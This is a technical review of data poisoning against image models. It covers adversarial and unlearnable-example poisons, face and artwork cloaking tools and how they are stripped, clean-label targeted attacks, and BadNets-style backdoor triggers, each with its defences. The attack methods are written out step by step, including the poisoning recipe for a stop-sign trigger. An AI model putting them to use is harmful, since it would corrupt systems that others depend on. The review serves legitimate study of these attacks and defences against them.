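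Untargeted poisons reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 66.56 per cent to 36.63 per cent, and class-targeted poisons reduced it to 1.45 per cent. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks push images into relatively few of the thousand classes, so the added features barely predict the label and the network ignores them. Class-targeted poisons give each class its own misleading pattern.

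### A linear example

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, analyse the same effect in a model simple enough to work out by hand. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature that averages y, and many weak features that each average 0.01y. Every feature also has noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The best classifier uses these averages as weights, 1 for the strong feature and 0.01 for each weak one. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features. On a positive example, the strong feature adds 1 to the score on average, and the weak ones together add 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is also 1. The score averages 2 with a standard deviation of √2, so it is positive 92.1 per cent of the time.

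An attacker with ε = 0.02 can move the average of every weak feature from 0.01y to −0.01y. A classifier trained on the shifted data gives each weak feature a weight of −0.01. On clean data the strong feature contributes 1 but the weak features together contribute −1, so the classifier is right only half the time. With more weak features it would do worse than chance, as the poisoned ResNet-18 did.

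The attacker can also move the weak features the other way, to 0.03y, which makes the training data easier to classify. The classifier then relies too much on the weak features and loses a little accuracy.

| Training data | Average weak feature when y = +1 | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01 | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Loss raised | −0.01 | 50.0% | 84.1% |
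| Loss lowered | 0.03 | 89.7% | 92.1% |

The last column is for the best linear classifier under attack with ε = 0.02. This classifier reduces the size of every weight by 0.02 and ignores any feature whose average is smaller than 0.02. After the first attack it uses only the strong feature, and after the second it gives the weak features almost exactly their original importance.

In this example, a single FGSM step against the clean classifier produces the loss-raising poisons, apart from a negligible change to the strong feature. Further PGD steps would change nothing, because the slopes have the same signs everywhere. FGSM therefore poisons a linear model as effectively as PGD does, and its weakness in the CIFAR-10 tests must be related to the non-linearity of deep networks.

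### Clean data and adversarial training

The poisons lose most of their effect once the victim has some clean data. Fowl and colleagues compared networks trained on part of CIFAR-10 in its clean form with networks that also trained on poisoned versions of the rest:

| Clean share of the training set | Clean images only | Clean images and poisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
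| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

Poisoning 90 per cent of the training data therefore does little damage. It works better as a way to stop others from benefiting from the data, because adding 45,000 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones raises accuracy by only three points.

Among the defences that don't need clean data, only adversarial training worked well, raising accuracy on class-targeted poisons from 7.25 to 83.01 per cent. The next best, which limits each example's gradient and adds noise to it, reached 24.61 per cent. Blurring the images reached 11.94 per cent.

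Tao and colleagues show why adversarial training helps. Let x′ = x + δ be a poison, with δ within the budget ε. The clean image x is then also within ε of x′, so it is one of the images that an attacker starting from x′ could reach. Its loss can't exceed the worst loss in that range:

J(θ, x, y) ≤ max J(θ, x′ + δ′, y), where the maximum is over all δ′ with ‖δ′‖∞ ≤ ε

Averaged over the training set, the ordinary loss on the clean images is therefore never higher than the adversarial loss on the poisoned ones. Reducing the adversarial loss lowers the upper bound on the clean loss, even if the trainer never sees a clean image. Tao and colleagues prove the same result for whole distributions of data. The bound holds for any classifier and for any poisons within the budget, however the attacker computed them.

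The bound doesn't guarantee that the adversarial loss can be made small. It doesn't apply if the trainer's ε is smaller than the attacker's, and it becomes loose if the trainer's ε is much larger. In practice, a smaller ε may still work. When Tao and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the poisons' perturbations to 0.5, adversarial training worked best with limits between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack.

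They also tested six attacks on ResNet-18 with a max-norm budget of 8/255. Ordinary training on the poisoned data gave accuracies from 9.40 to 61.35 per cent, and adversarial training gave 82.84 to 86.74 per cent. Adversarial training on clean data gave 85.18 per cent, so the defence removed nearly all the harm the poisons did. The remaining loss came from adversarial training itself, which lowered accuracy on clean data by about nine points compared with ordinary training. This loss can be much larger on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent under adversarial training, without any poisons.

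### Attacks that lower the loss

An attacker can also reverse the sign of the FGSM step and make the correct answer more likely:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This looks like a favour, but it can do harm both at inference and in training.

| | At inference | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss raised | FGSM: a good model misclassifies the altered inputs | Adversarial poisons: the model learns features under the wrong labels |
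| Loss lowered | "False friends": a bad model looks good on altered test data | Unlearnable examples: the model learns the perturbations instead of the content |

*With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined the case at inference. The attacker wants a bad model to pass its tests before deployment, and uses PGD to perturb the test images so that the model classifies them correctly. A ResNet-18 trained on data with 90 per cent noisy labels scored 9.8 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 images and 100 per cent on the perturbed ones. Even a small untrained network went from 8.56 to 99.56 per cent.

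Perturbing the test images can hide the poisoning. A larger network trained on poisoned images scored 10.42 per cent on clean test data, which any operator would notice, but 100 per cent on perturbed test data. The attacker must control the test images and have the model or a good surrogate for it, which are demanding requirements. Still, test accuracy is a reliable check for this kind of poisoning only if the test data come from a trustworthy source. Adversarial training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

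The training-set version comes from *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021). The method alternates between training a model briefly on the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations with PGD to lower that model's loss further. It stops when the model makes almost no errors. An example that the model already classifies with near certainty barely changes the weights, and Huang and colleagues likewise describe their perturbations as tricking the model into "believing" that it has nothing to learn.

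A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 19.93 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 data when each image had its own perturbation, and 16.42 per cent when all the images of a class shared one. A shared perturbation works more simply because the network can learn the pattern and ignore the picture. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, even random patterns, one for each class, reduced accuracy to 10.12 per cent and took six seconds to make. However, Huang and colleagues found that a trainer can avoid the effect of random patterns by stopping early, before the network comes to depend on them.

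The two poisoning methods differ in how much they benefit from a changing model. When the 2021 team computed per-image perturbations on a fixed model, raising the loss towards a chosen wrong class reduced accuracy to 15.70 per cent, but lowering the loss reduced it only to 61.35 per cent. The methods ranked the same way in the linear example. Huang and colleagues got a much better result from lowering the loss, which suggests that loss-lowering perturbations work best when they and the model develop together.

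Huang and colleagues had also tried raising the loss with 20 steps of PGD, and found that the network learned almost normally unless all the images of a class shared a perturbation. This seems to contradict Fowl and colleagues, whose poisons were already strong at 50 steps. The number of steps may explain part of the difference. Fowl and colleagues also report that the strength of untargeted poisons varies a good deal with the random starting point, and that their figures are for one of their better sets.

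Adversarial training weakens unlearnable examples too, restoring accuracy to about 79 per cent in Huang and colleagues' tests. To counter this, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduces perturbations that minimise the adversarial loss instead of the ordinary one. Each step must first find the worst perturbation the trainer might apply, which adds a third optimisation inside the other two.

### Poisoning one's own pictures

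A saboteur usually controls only part of a training set, such as the pictures they publish. Huang and colleagues perturbed the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection, then trained a face recognition model on the whole collection. The model recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for everybody else. Class-targeted adversarial poisons reduced the recognition rate for the 50 people to 8 per cent.

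The protection was weaker against face verification, the task of determining whether two photographs show the same person. The clean photographs of the other 10,525 people were enough for the model to learn how to tell faces apart in general.

Face-cloaking tools offer this kind of protection to the public. Fawkes, released in July 2020, had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, and LowKey followed in January 2021. Both compute adversarial examples on known face recognition models, in the hope that the examples transfer to whatever model a company trains on scraped photographs. A model trained on cloaked pictures of a person should fail to recognize them in an ordinary picture, such as a frame from a security camera.

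Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, protects artwork and other images from people who train image generators. It can change a picture of a dog, for example, so that its features resemble a cat's while people still see a dog (Shan, Ding and colleagues, *Nightshade*, 2023). A generator trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when a user asks for dogs.

Poisoned images compete mainly with the other training images of the same concept, which are a small fraction of the billions a generator may train on. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, only about 0.1 per cent of the captions contain the word "dog", and over 92 per cent of concepts appear in fewer than 0.04 per cent. Pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs took 500 to 1,000 poisoned images to succeed. Nightshade needed fewer than 100 to control what Stable Diffusion XL, then the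 newest model in its series, drew for a given concept. The damage also spread to related concepts, and attacks on 250 different concepts left the model unable to draw anything meaningful.

Shan and colleagues want to make it costly for companies to ignore requests not to scrape, which is a more modest goal than making pictures useless to every future model. Nightshade can succeed even if the trainer has plenty of clean pictures, as long as the trainer can't pick out the poisoned ones.

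### The trainer moves last

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that cloaking can't protect people for long, because the user commits to a perturbation when the picture goes online and the trainer can respond afterwards. The order is reversed at inference, where the defender commits to a model and the attacker can adapt to it. In Barreno and colleagues' games, the defender picks a learning algorithm first, but a company that keeps its scraped pictures can pick another one years later.

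The trainer can adapt to a particular cloaking tool. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so anyone can run them on a collection of faces and train a model to treat the cloaked and original pictures of each person alike. A standard model failed on 55 to 77 per cent of clean pictures of cloaked users, compared with 8 per cent for other people. After the new training, cloaked users were no harder to recognise than the average person. This training is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the cloaked pictures can't change in response to the new model. A separate detector identified cloaked pictures with 99.8 per cent precision and recall, so cloaking might draw attention to its users.

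The trainer can also wait for better models. An updated version of Fawkes caused 100 per cent error on the model it was designed to fool, but failed against MagFace, a face recognition model published eight months after Fawkes was first released. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a model based on CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. Switching to a newer cloak doesn't help much either. When half of a user's pictures had the original Fawkes cloak and half the updated one, the error rate on the model that the update targeted was only 6 per cent.

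Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested one cloaked user at a time on well-curated collections of celebrity photographs, which may have made the trainer's task easier. But they also assumed that users cloak every picture, which made the task harder, since a single uncloaked picture was enough to weaken the protection significantly. Their argument also depends on faces changing so slowly that old pictures stay useful for a decade or more. It applies less to a saboteur, who may need the model to fail only until somebody notices.

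### Protection in 2025 and 2026

Most trainers no longer start from random weights, and this undermines unlearnable examples. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and continued its training on Huang and colleagues' perturbed CIFAR-10 images. It reached 61.82 per cent accuracy, compared with 16.42 per cent for a network trained from scratch. Another method gave almost no protection: accuracy was 82.72 per cent, compared with 84.10 per cent for clean images. A pretrained network already has features for real image content, so it relies less on shortcuts. As Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, the protection gradually returned.

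Li and colleagues' own method, BAIT, adds one class's perturbation to images of another class and adjusts it until the model outputs the perturbation's class, overriding what the image shows. This reduced the pretrained network's accuracy to 14.40 per cent. But when the trainer first compressed the images heavily as JPEGs, accuracy rose to 68.08 per cent, close to the 73.95 per cent for clean images compressed the same way. Li and colleagues point out that this much compression visibly degrades the images, but a trainer may care only about accuracy.

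The owner may also have to guess which pretrained model the trainer will use. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), perturbations made with one set of ImageNet weights reduced accuracy to 28 per cent when the trainer started from the same weights, but only to 45 per cent or more with other weights. BAIT transferred better, reducing accuracy to 20.58 per cent for a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet.

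Newer methods do better when only some of the data are protected. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network trained on the clean half of a data set scored 91.16 per cent, but adding the perturbed half reduced this to 69.68 per cent. Fowl and colleagues' poisons, mixed with clean data in the same proportion, had lowered accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point. A trainer who can tell the halves apart could still discard the perturbed one. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) finds that existing methods lose protection when they cover only part of the data, but perturbing every image of one class still brings accuracy on that class close to zero.

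The tools that artists use have fared worse. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public tools to produce protected images and trained a system to recognise and remove the perturbations. It detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images with no false alarms, and effectively removed their protection. By then, Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, had almost nine million downloads in total, according to the University of Cambridge. Removing the protection harms artists because it makes their pictures usable for training again, whereas a trainer who only detects protected pictures and discards them does what the artists wanted.

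Removing perturbations may not require a special system. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with prompts such as "Denoise the image". One test used Mist, a tool meant to stop people from fine-tuning a generator to imitate an artist. When the researchers fine-tuned a generator on protected Van Gogh paintings, an automatic classifier ranked his style among its top three predictions for 1.3 per cent of the resulting pictures. When they denoised the paintings first, the figure was 74.6 per cent, although his style ranked first for only 4.1 per cent.

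Pleimling and colleagues did not test Nightshade. They found that LightShed failed to remove Mist's perturbations properly, so a specialised remover may not work on every tool. They also tried to make SIREN, a protection scheme, withstand their own attack. SIREN marks pictures so that their owner can later detect whether somebody has fine-tuned a generator on them. Even when they included the denoiser when computing the marks, denoising reduced the detection rate from 99 per cent to zero.

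## Poisoning aimed at one chosen test image

Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify one chosen test image by changing other images that the model trains on, whereas FGSM changes the test image itself. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker who wants the system to label one particular bag "safe" alters a small part of its training set. The trained system passes its tests and works normally on other luggage, but it labels that bag "safe".

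### Why the labels stay correct

The simplest targeted poison is a copy of the target image with the wrong label. A deep network can memorise it, but the attacker needs control over the labels, and a person checking the data could easily spot the mistake. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) therefore studies clean-label poisons, which have to look like what their labels say. For example, a poison labelled "frog" has to look like a frog.

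This makes the poisons harder to compute, but it lets outsiders carry out the attack by posting the pictures online and waiting for a program that collects training data to find them. Human reviewers offer little protection. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of the poisons with altered content and correct labels.

### Feature collision with a frozen network

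Developers often take a network somebody else has trained and retrain only its last layer for a new task, keeping the other layers frozen. The frozen layers turn each image x into a list of features f(x), and the last layer is a linear classifier on those features. Shafahi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the frozen network but not the new training images.

Suppose the attacker wants the retrained network to label a picture t of a fish as a dog. The attacker starts from a picture b of a dog and looks for an image x that minimises

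‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the fish, and the second keeps x looking like the dog. The constant β balances the two. Because retraining doesn't change f, the attacker avoids the bilevel problem.

The result is an adversarial example: it looks like a dog, but a classifier trained on clean data would call it a fish. Retraining with the label "dog" corrects this error by moving the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The fish has nearly the same features, so it usually ends up there too. If w holds the last layer's weights, the scores of the two images differ by at most

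|w·f(x) − w·f(t)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂

If the poison's score is on the dog side by more than this amount, the fish's score must be on the dog side too. Training doesn't correct this error because the fish isn't in the training set.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on Inception v3 with 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and a single poison image. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, and the attack succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6 per cent, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 per cent on average. Limiting the change to 2 grey levels per pixel did not lower the success rate.

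The setting helped the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues don't expect a perfect success rate in general. They also point out that training on such a poison resembles adversarial training, since the poison is an adversarial example with its correct label. This training makes the network more robust to similar altered dog images, but as a side effect the network misclassifies the unaltered fish image.

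### Training every layer

A single poison image fails when the victim retrains the whole network. The early layers adapt until the poison's features resemble those of other images with its label, while the target's position in feature space stays the same. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this on CIFAR-10 by blending a faint copy of the target, at 30 per cent opacity, into 50 different base images. This made it harder for training to separate the target from all the poisons, and the attack caused the network to label a bird as a dog about 60 per cent of the time.

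That network still started from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from random weights. It approximates the bilevel problem by differentiating through a few training steps. Geiping and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 days on one graphics card, while their own method took less than four hours.

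### Matching gradients

Geiping and colleagues start from the mislabelled copy of the target that the attacker isn't allowed to insert. Training on that copy would move the parameters against the gradient

gₜ = ∇_θ J(θ, t, y′)

where t is the target and y′ is the wrong label. The attacker therefore looks for small changes δᵢ to images that really belong to class y′, so that training on them moves the parameters in the same direction. If gₚ is the sum of the poisons' gradients ∇_θ J(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, y′), the attacker minimises

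1 − (gₜ·gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖), with every ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The attacker matches only their directions because their lengths vary too much during training. The procedure resembles PGD with random restarts. The parameters θ come from one network trained on clean data and stay fixed throughout.

If the cosine is positive, a small training step on the poisons lowers the loss for the wrong label, so the wrong answer becomes more likely. Geiping and colleagues prove that training keeps lowering this loss if the overall training gradient stays aligned with gₜ and the steps are small enough. This alignment isn't guaranteed, because the attacker optimises it for one set of parameters and the victim's network passes through many others. In a test run, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned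 negative on clean data.

Random flips and crops of the training images, which are standard, reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 32.5 per cent in one comparison on CIFAR-10. When the attacker applied similar transformations while computing the poisons, the rate rose back to 91.25 per cent.

The main results for the two methods are:

| Attack and data | Layers trained | Poison fraction | Limit on each poison | Trials | Success |
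|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, ImageNet dogs and fish | Last only | 0.06% (1 image) | Euclidean penalty, or ε = 2/255 | 1,099 targets | 100% |
| Feature collision, CIFAR-10 | All, from pretrained weights | 0.1% (50 images) | Euclidean penalty, 30% watermark | 30 | About 60% |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | All, from scratch | 1% (500 images) | ε = 16/255 | 10 targets, 8 networks each | 90% |
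| Gradient matching, ImageNet | All, from scratch | 0.05% | ε = 8/255 | 10 targets, 1 network each | 80% |

In the same CIFAR-10 test, feature collision succeeded 1.25 per cent of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The ImageNet figure comes from only ten trained networks.

The small poison fractions are also misleading. All the poisons come from one class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.05 per cent of the data is about half of that class. A single website is unlikely to supply that many of a class's images. For *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest source for each class provided between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results.

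Geiping and colleagues ran a black-box test by uploading a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, or roughly the whole class, with a budget of 32 grey levels. They tried one target image and trained five models. One model ranked the attacker's label first, and all five ranked it in their top five.

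### The same goal with FGSM

FGSM is far easier than poisoning if the attacker can alter the input, and an attacker with access to the model can immediately check whether the attack worked. A poisoner has to choose the target before training, get images into the training set, and wait until deployment to learn whether the attack succeeded.

The poisoner never has to alter the test input. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk, where a person can't wear strange accessories to fool the camera. They also describe a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email but can't edit that email. A defender who checks test inputs for perturbations won't detect the attack, because the target is unmodified.

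But the poisoner has to know that image almost exactly. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, flipping the target horizontally cut feature collision's success rate from 92 to 7 per cent. A bag on a conveyor belt could easily differ more than that from the attacker's photograph, so the luggage example is less realistic than an attack on a fixed digital file.

### How much the test settings matter

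Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced several published attacks and then changed one part of each experiment at a time. Their starting point for feature collision was the small CIFAR-10 network with 50 poisons. Each figure below comes from 100 trials:

| Change to the experiment | Success of feature collision |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Standard optimiser, normalised data, random flips and crops | 51% |
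| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% |
| Changes limited to 8/255 | 7% |
| Pretraining on a different data set (CIFAR-100) | 16% |
| Poisons computed on a different architecture | 4% |

The re-evaluation also showed that some supposedly clean-label poisons were visibly damaged, including an image of a cat that had become unrecognisable. Tom Goldstein, one of its authors, also helped invent the attacks in *Poison Frogs* and *Witches' Brew*.

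The results are compatible with the experiment with dogs and fish, which used a frozen network and a much smaller training set. But feature collision did poorly in their standard benchmark even with a frozen network. With 25 poisons among 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255, it succeeded 22 per cent of the time when the attacker knew the network and 7 per cent when the attacker didn't.

Gradient matching transferred better to other architectures, but its success rate still fell sharply. With 500 poisons and a budget of 8/255, it succeeded 45 per cent of the time against ResNet-18, the architecture used to compute the poisons, 25 per cent against MobileNetV2 and 8 per cent against VGG11. Geiping and colleagues raised the VGG11 figure to 35 per cent by computing the poisons on several architectures together, including VGG11, so that result doesn't measure transfer to an unfamiliar architecture.

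Two experiments with the same poison fraction aren't necessarily comparable. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the fraction at 1 per cent while they enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46 to 78 per cent, but the success rate of another attack, convex polytope, fell from 100 to 26 per cent. Convex polytope, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), surrounds the target with poisons in feature space instead of placing each one on top of it. If a linear last layer assigns all the surrounding poisons to one class, it must assign the target to that class too.

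Success also depends on the choice of target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, with each of the nine other classes as the wrong answer. The average success rate was 78.94 per cent, but 59 per cent of the attacks worked in every trial, while 17 per cent worked in less than 40 per cent of trials.

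They could partly predict how hard a test image would be to attack without running an attack, by training 100 clean networks and recording how often each image was classified correctly over the course of training. Attacks succeeded 47.28 per cent of the time on planes that the networks nearly always classified correctly, compared with 93.83 per cent on those they classified correctly least often. Some of this gap may exist because some images were already misclassified as the attacker wanted. Across all ten classes, an unpoisoned model gave the attacker's chosen answer in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class. This method of prediction failed on TinyImageNet, a harder data set with 200 classes.

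Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets. This makes sense when the attacker needs one specific image misclassified, such as the picture of a particular bag. An attacker who can choose among many images will pick an easy one, so a defender facing that attacker should worry about the easy targets.

### Filtering the training data

Feature collision leaves a trace in the training data, because a poison labelled "frog" lies among airplanes in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) discards a training image if its label isn't the most common one among its k nearest neighbours. With k = 5,000, the number of CIFAR-10 training images in each class, this removed 799 of 800 poisons and only 0.6 per cent of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded afterwards, and test accuracy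 was 74.6 per cent, about the same as for a network trained without poisons.

Attackers can respond by adding more poisons. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that most poisons pass the filter when they outnumber the images in the target's true class, because each poison's neighbours are then mainly other poisons. In one test with fewer poisons, the filter stopped the attack completely only by discarding more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

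Gradient matching avoids the problem in another way: its poisons don't need to resemble the target in feature space, so they stay among the clean images of their own class. Geiping and colleagues tried an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 poisons, which made up 40 per cent of one class. Of the 500 images the filter discarded, 248 were poisons. Removing 500 at random from that class would have caught about 200.

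Newer defences do better against gradient matching. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that a statistical test detected it on CIFAR-10 in an experiment with 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models. Han and colleagues' SAGE compares each training image with a small set that an expert has verified, including some confirmed poisons. In their CIFAR-10 tests of feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons and reduced the attacks' success rate to 5 per cent or less, while discarding less than 2 per cent of the training data. The first confirmed poisons are hard to get because human inspectors miss most poisons.

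### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A trainer can also leave the poisons in the data and limit their influence. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that poisons tend to produce larger gradients than clean examples, and that these gradients point in different directions. Their defence shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise. It uses an existing training method designed to protect the privacy of people in the data.

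They tested it against single feature-collision poisons added while a trained model continued learning. On CIFAR-10, strict clipping reduced the attack's success rate from 50 to 21 per cent, but the network lost 48 per cent of its original accuracy. Clipping combined with noise gave about the same protection with a 15 per cent loss of accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, clipping alone reduced the success rate to 1.33 per cent with a 4 per cent loss.

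Several poisons together can overcome the clipping, because it limits each gradient separately, not their sum. When Hong and colleagues let the attacker use more than one poison against a logistic regression model of customer purchases, the attack succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time at every clipping level. The strictest useful level only raised the average number of poisons needed from about one to five. Adding enough noise to reduce the success rate to 7.14 per cent also reduced the model's accuracy by three-quarters.

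Defending against gradient matching with the same kind of training greatly reduces accuracy, even on CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues had to give up more than 20 percentage points to bring the attack's success rate below 15 per cent.

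## Backdoors planted in training and used at inference

A backdoor attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small sticker, and poisons the training data so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. Later, the attacker can add the trigger to almost any input, including one that did not exist during training. A targeted poisoner doesn't have to alter the input, but has to know the exact test image before training starts.

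### A bright pixel in the corner

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer specifies the architecture, receives the parameters, and checks the network's accuracy on images the trainer has never seen. A malicious trainer can't add a separate trigger detector, because that would change the architecture, so the same weights have to recognise both the usual classes and the trigger.

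Poisoning the training set was enough to achieve this:

1. Pick a random share of the training images and copy them.
2. Stamp the trigger on each copy.
3. Give the copies the labels that the attacker wants.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the network.

In some runs, Gu and colleagues also had to change the step size or batch size, which a malicious trainer can do but an outsider who only supplies data can't.

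On MNIST, the trigger was either one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every original image, or a small pattern of bright pixels there. The single-pixel tests covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and digits with the trigger received the attacker's label at least 99.91 per cent of the time. The attack still worked when poisons made up 10 per cent of the training set.

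Logistic regression shows why the two tasks interfere so little. Each training example adds a multiple of its pixel values to the weights. The corner pixel is zero in every clean image, so only the poisons change its weight. At first the poisons also push the other weights the wrong way, since they are ordinary digits with false labels. But this push fades as the corner weight grows and the model fits the poisons.

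In the next test, the network had to label every digit with the trigger as the next digit up (and 9, presumably, as 0). A linear model could not do this, because the trigger would add a fixed amount to each class's score. That amount would have to be larger for 1 than for 0 to turn 0 into 1, larger for 2 than for 1 to turn 1 into 2, and so on up to 9, then larger for 0 than for 9, which is impossible. The convolutional network gave the intended label to 99.44 per cent of digits with the trigger. Its error on clean digits was 0.48 per cent, compared with 0.50 per cent for a network trained without the backdoor.

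### Stickers on traffic signs

Gu and colleagues then attacked a network that finds traffic signs in road photographs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers don't report what fraction of the training data they poisoned for these tests.

| Trigger and goal | Average clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
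| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square, stop sign to speed limit | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb, stop sign to speed limit | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower, stop sign to speed limit | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Yellow square, any sign to a random wrong class | 86.4% | 98.7% |

In the network backdoored with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, a larger drop than the averages show. A customer who checked each class separately might therefore have rejected the network. The attack also worked outside the data set. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

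The backdoor partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored network and retrained the rest on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9 per cent of clean signs correctly but only 61.6 per cent of signs with the trigger. A similar network derived from one without a backdoor scored 72.7 per cent on clean signs and 70.2 per cent on signs with the trigger. In the original backdoored network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only to the trigger. Multiplying these neurons' input weights by 20 before the retraining reduced accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1 per cent, but also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3 per cent.

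### Triggers compared with FGSM perturbations

An FGSM attacker uses a trained model's gradients to compute a perturbation for one image. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger before the model is trained and needs no gradients at inference, only a way to get the trigger into the input. FGSM exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor trigger would have little effect on a model trained without poisoned examples. In the traffic-sign tests, the yellow square reduced such a model's accuracy only from 90 to 82 per cent.

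FGSM perturbations and backdoor triggers also differ in size and spread. At ε = 0.25, FGSM may shift all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by a quarter of their range, for a total Euclidean length of up to 7. The single-pixel trigger has a length of about 1, but it changes that pixel by nearly its full range, about four times what the FGSM budget allows. A defence designed for small changes to every pixel therefore may not work against a trigger. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and respond to them.

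### One perturbation for most images

A single perturbation can also fool an honestly trained network on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one change v that

- satisfies ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε
- changes the network's answer on at least a chosen share of all natural images

Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images. For each image x, if the model already classifies x + v differently from x, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that moves x + v across the class boundary, adds it to v, and brings v back within the budget. It repeats the pass until v fools the model on enough of the images.

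Perturbations computed from 10,000 sample images and limited to 10 grey levels per pixel changed the answers of six ImageNet networks on 77.8 to 93.7 per cent of images outside the sample. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 changed the other five networks' answers on 54 to 74 per cent of images. Computing a perturbation requires access to a network, but afterwards anyone can add it to a new image without calculating another gradient, as with a backdoor trigger.

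In logistic regression, one pattern works for every image with the same label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a weaker version of this in deep networks. They collected the smallest change that would take each of many images to the decision boundary, and most of these changes lay close to a space of few dimensions. A random change within a 100-dimensional space of this kind fooled a network on nearly 38 per cent of new images, while an unrestricted random change of the same size fooled it on 10 per cent.

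Universal perturbations also resemble triggers in that the images they fooled mostly ended up in a few "dominant" classes, even though the algorithm that finds them accepts any wrong answer. Someone who inspects only the finished model may therefore find a fixed pattern that sends many kinds of images to the same class and not know whether an attacker planted it.

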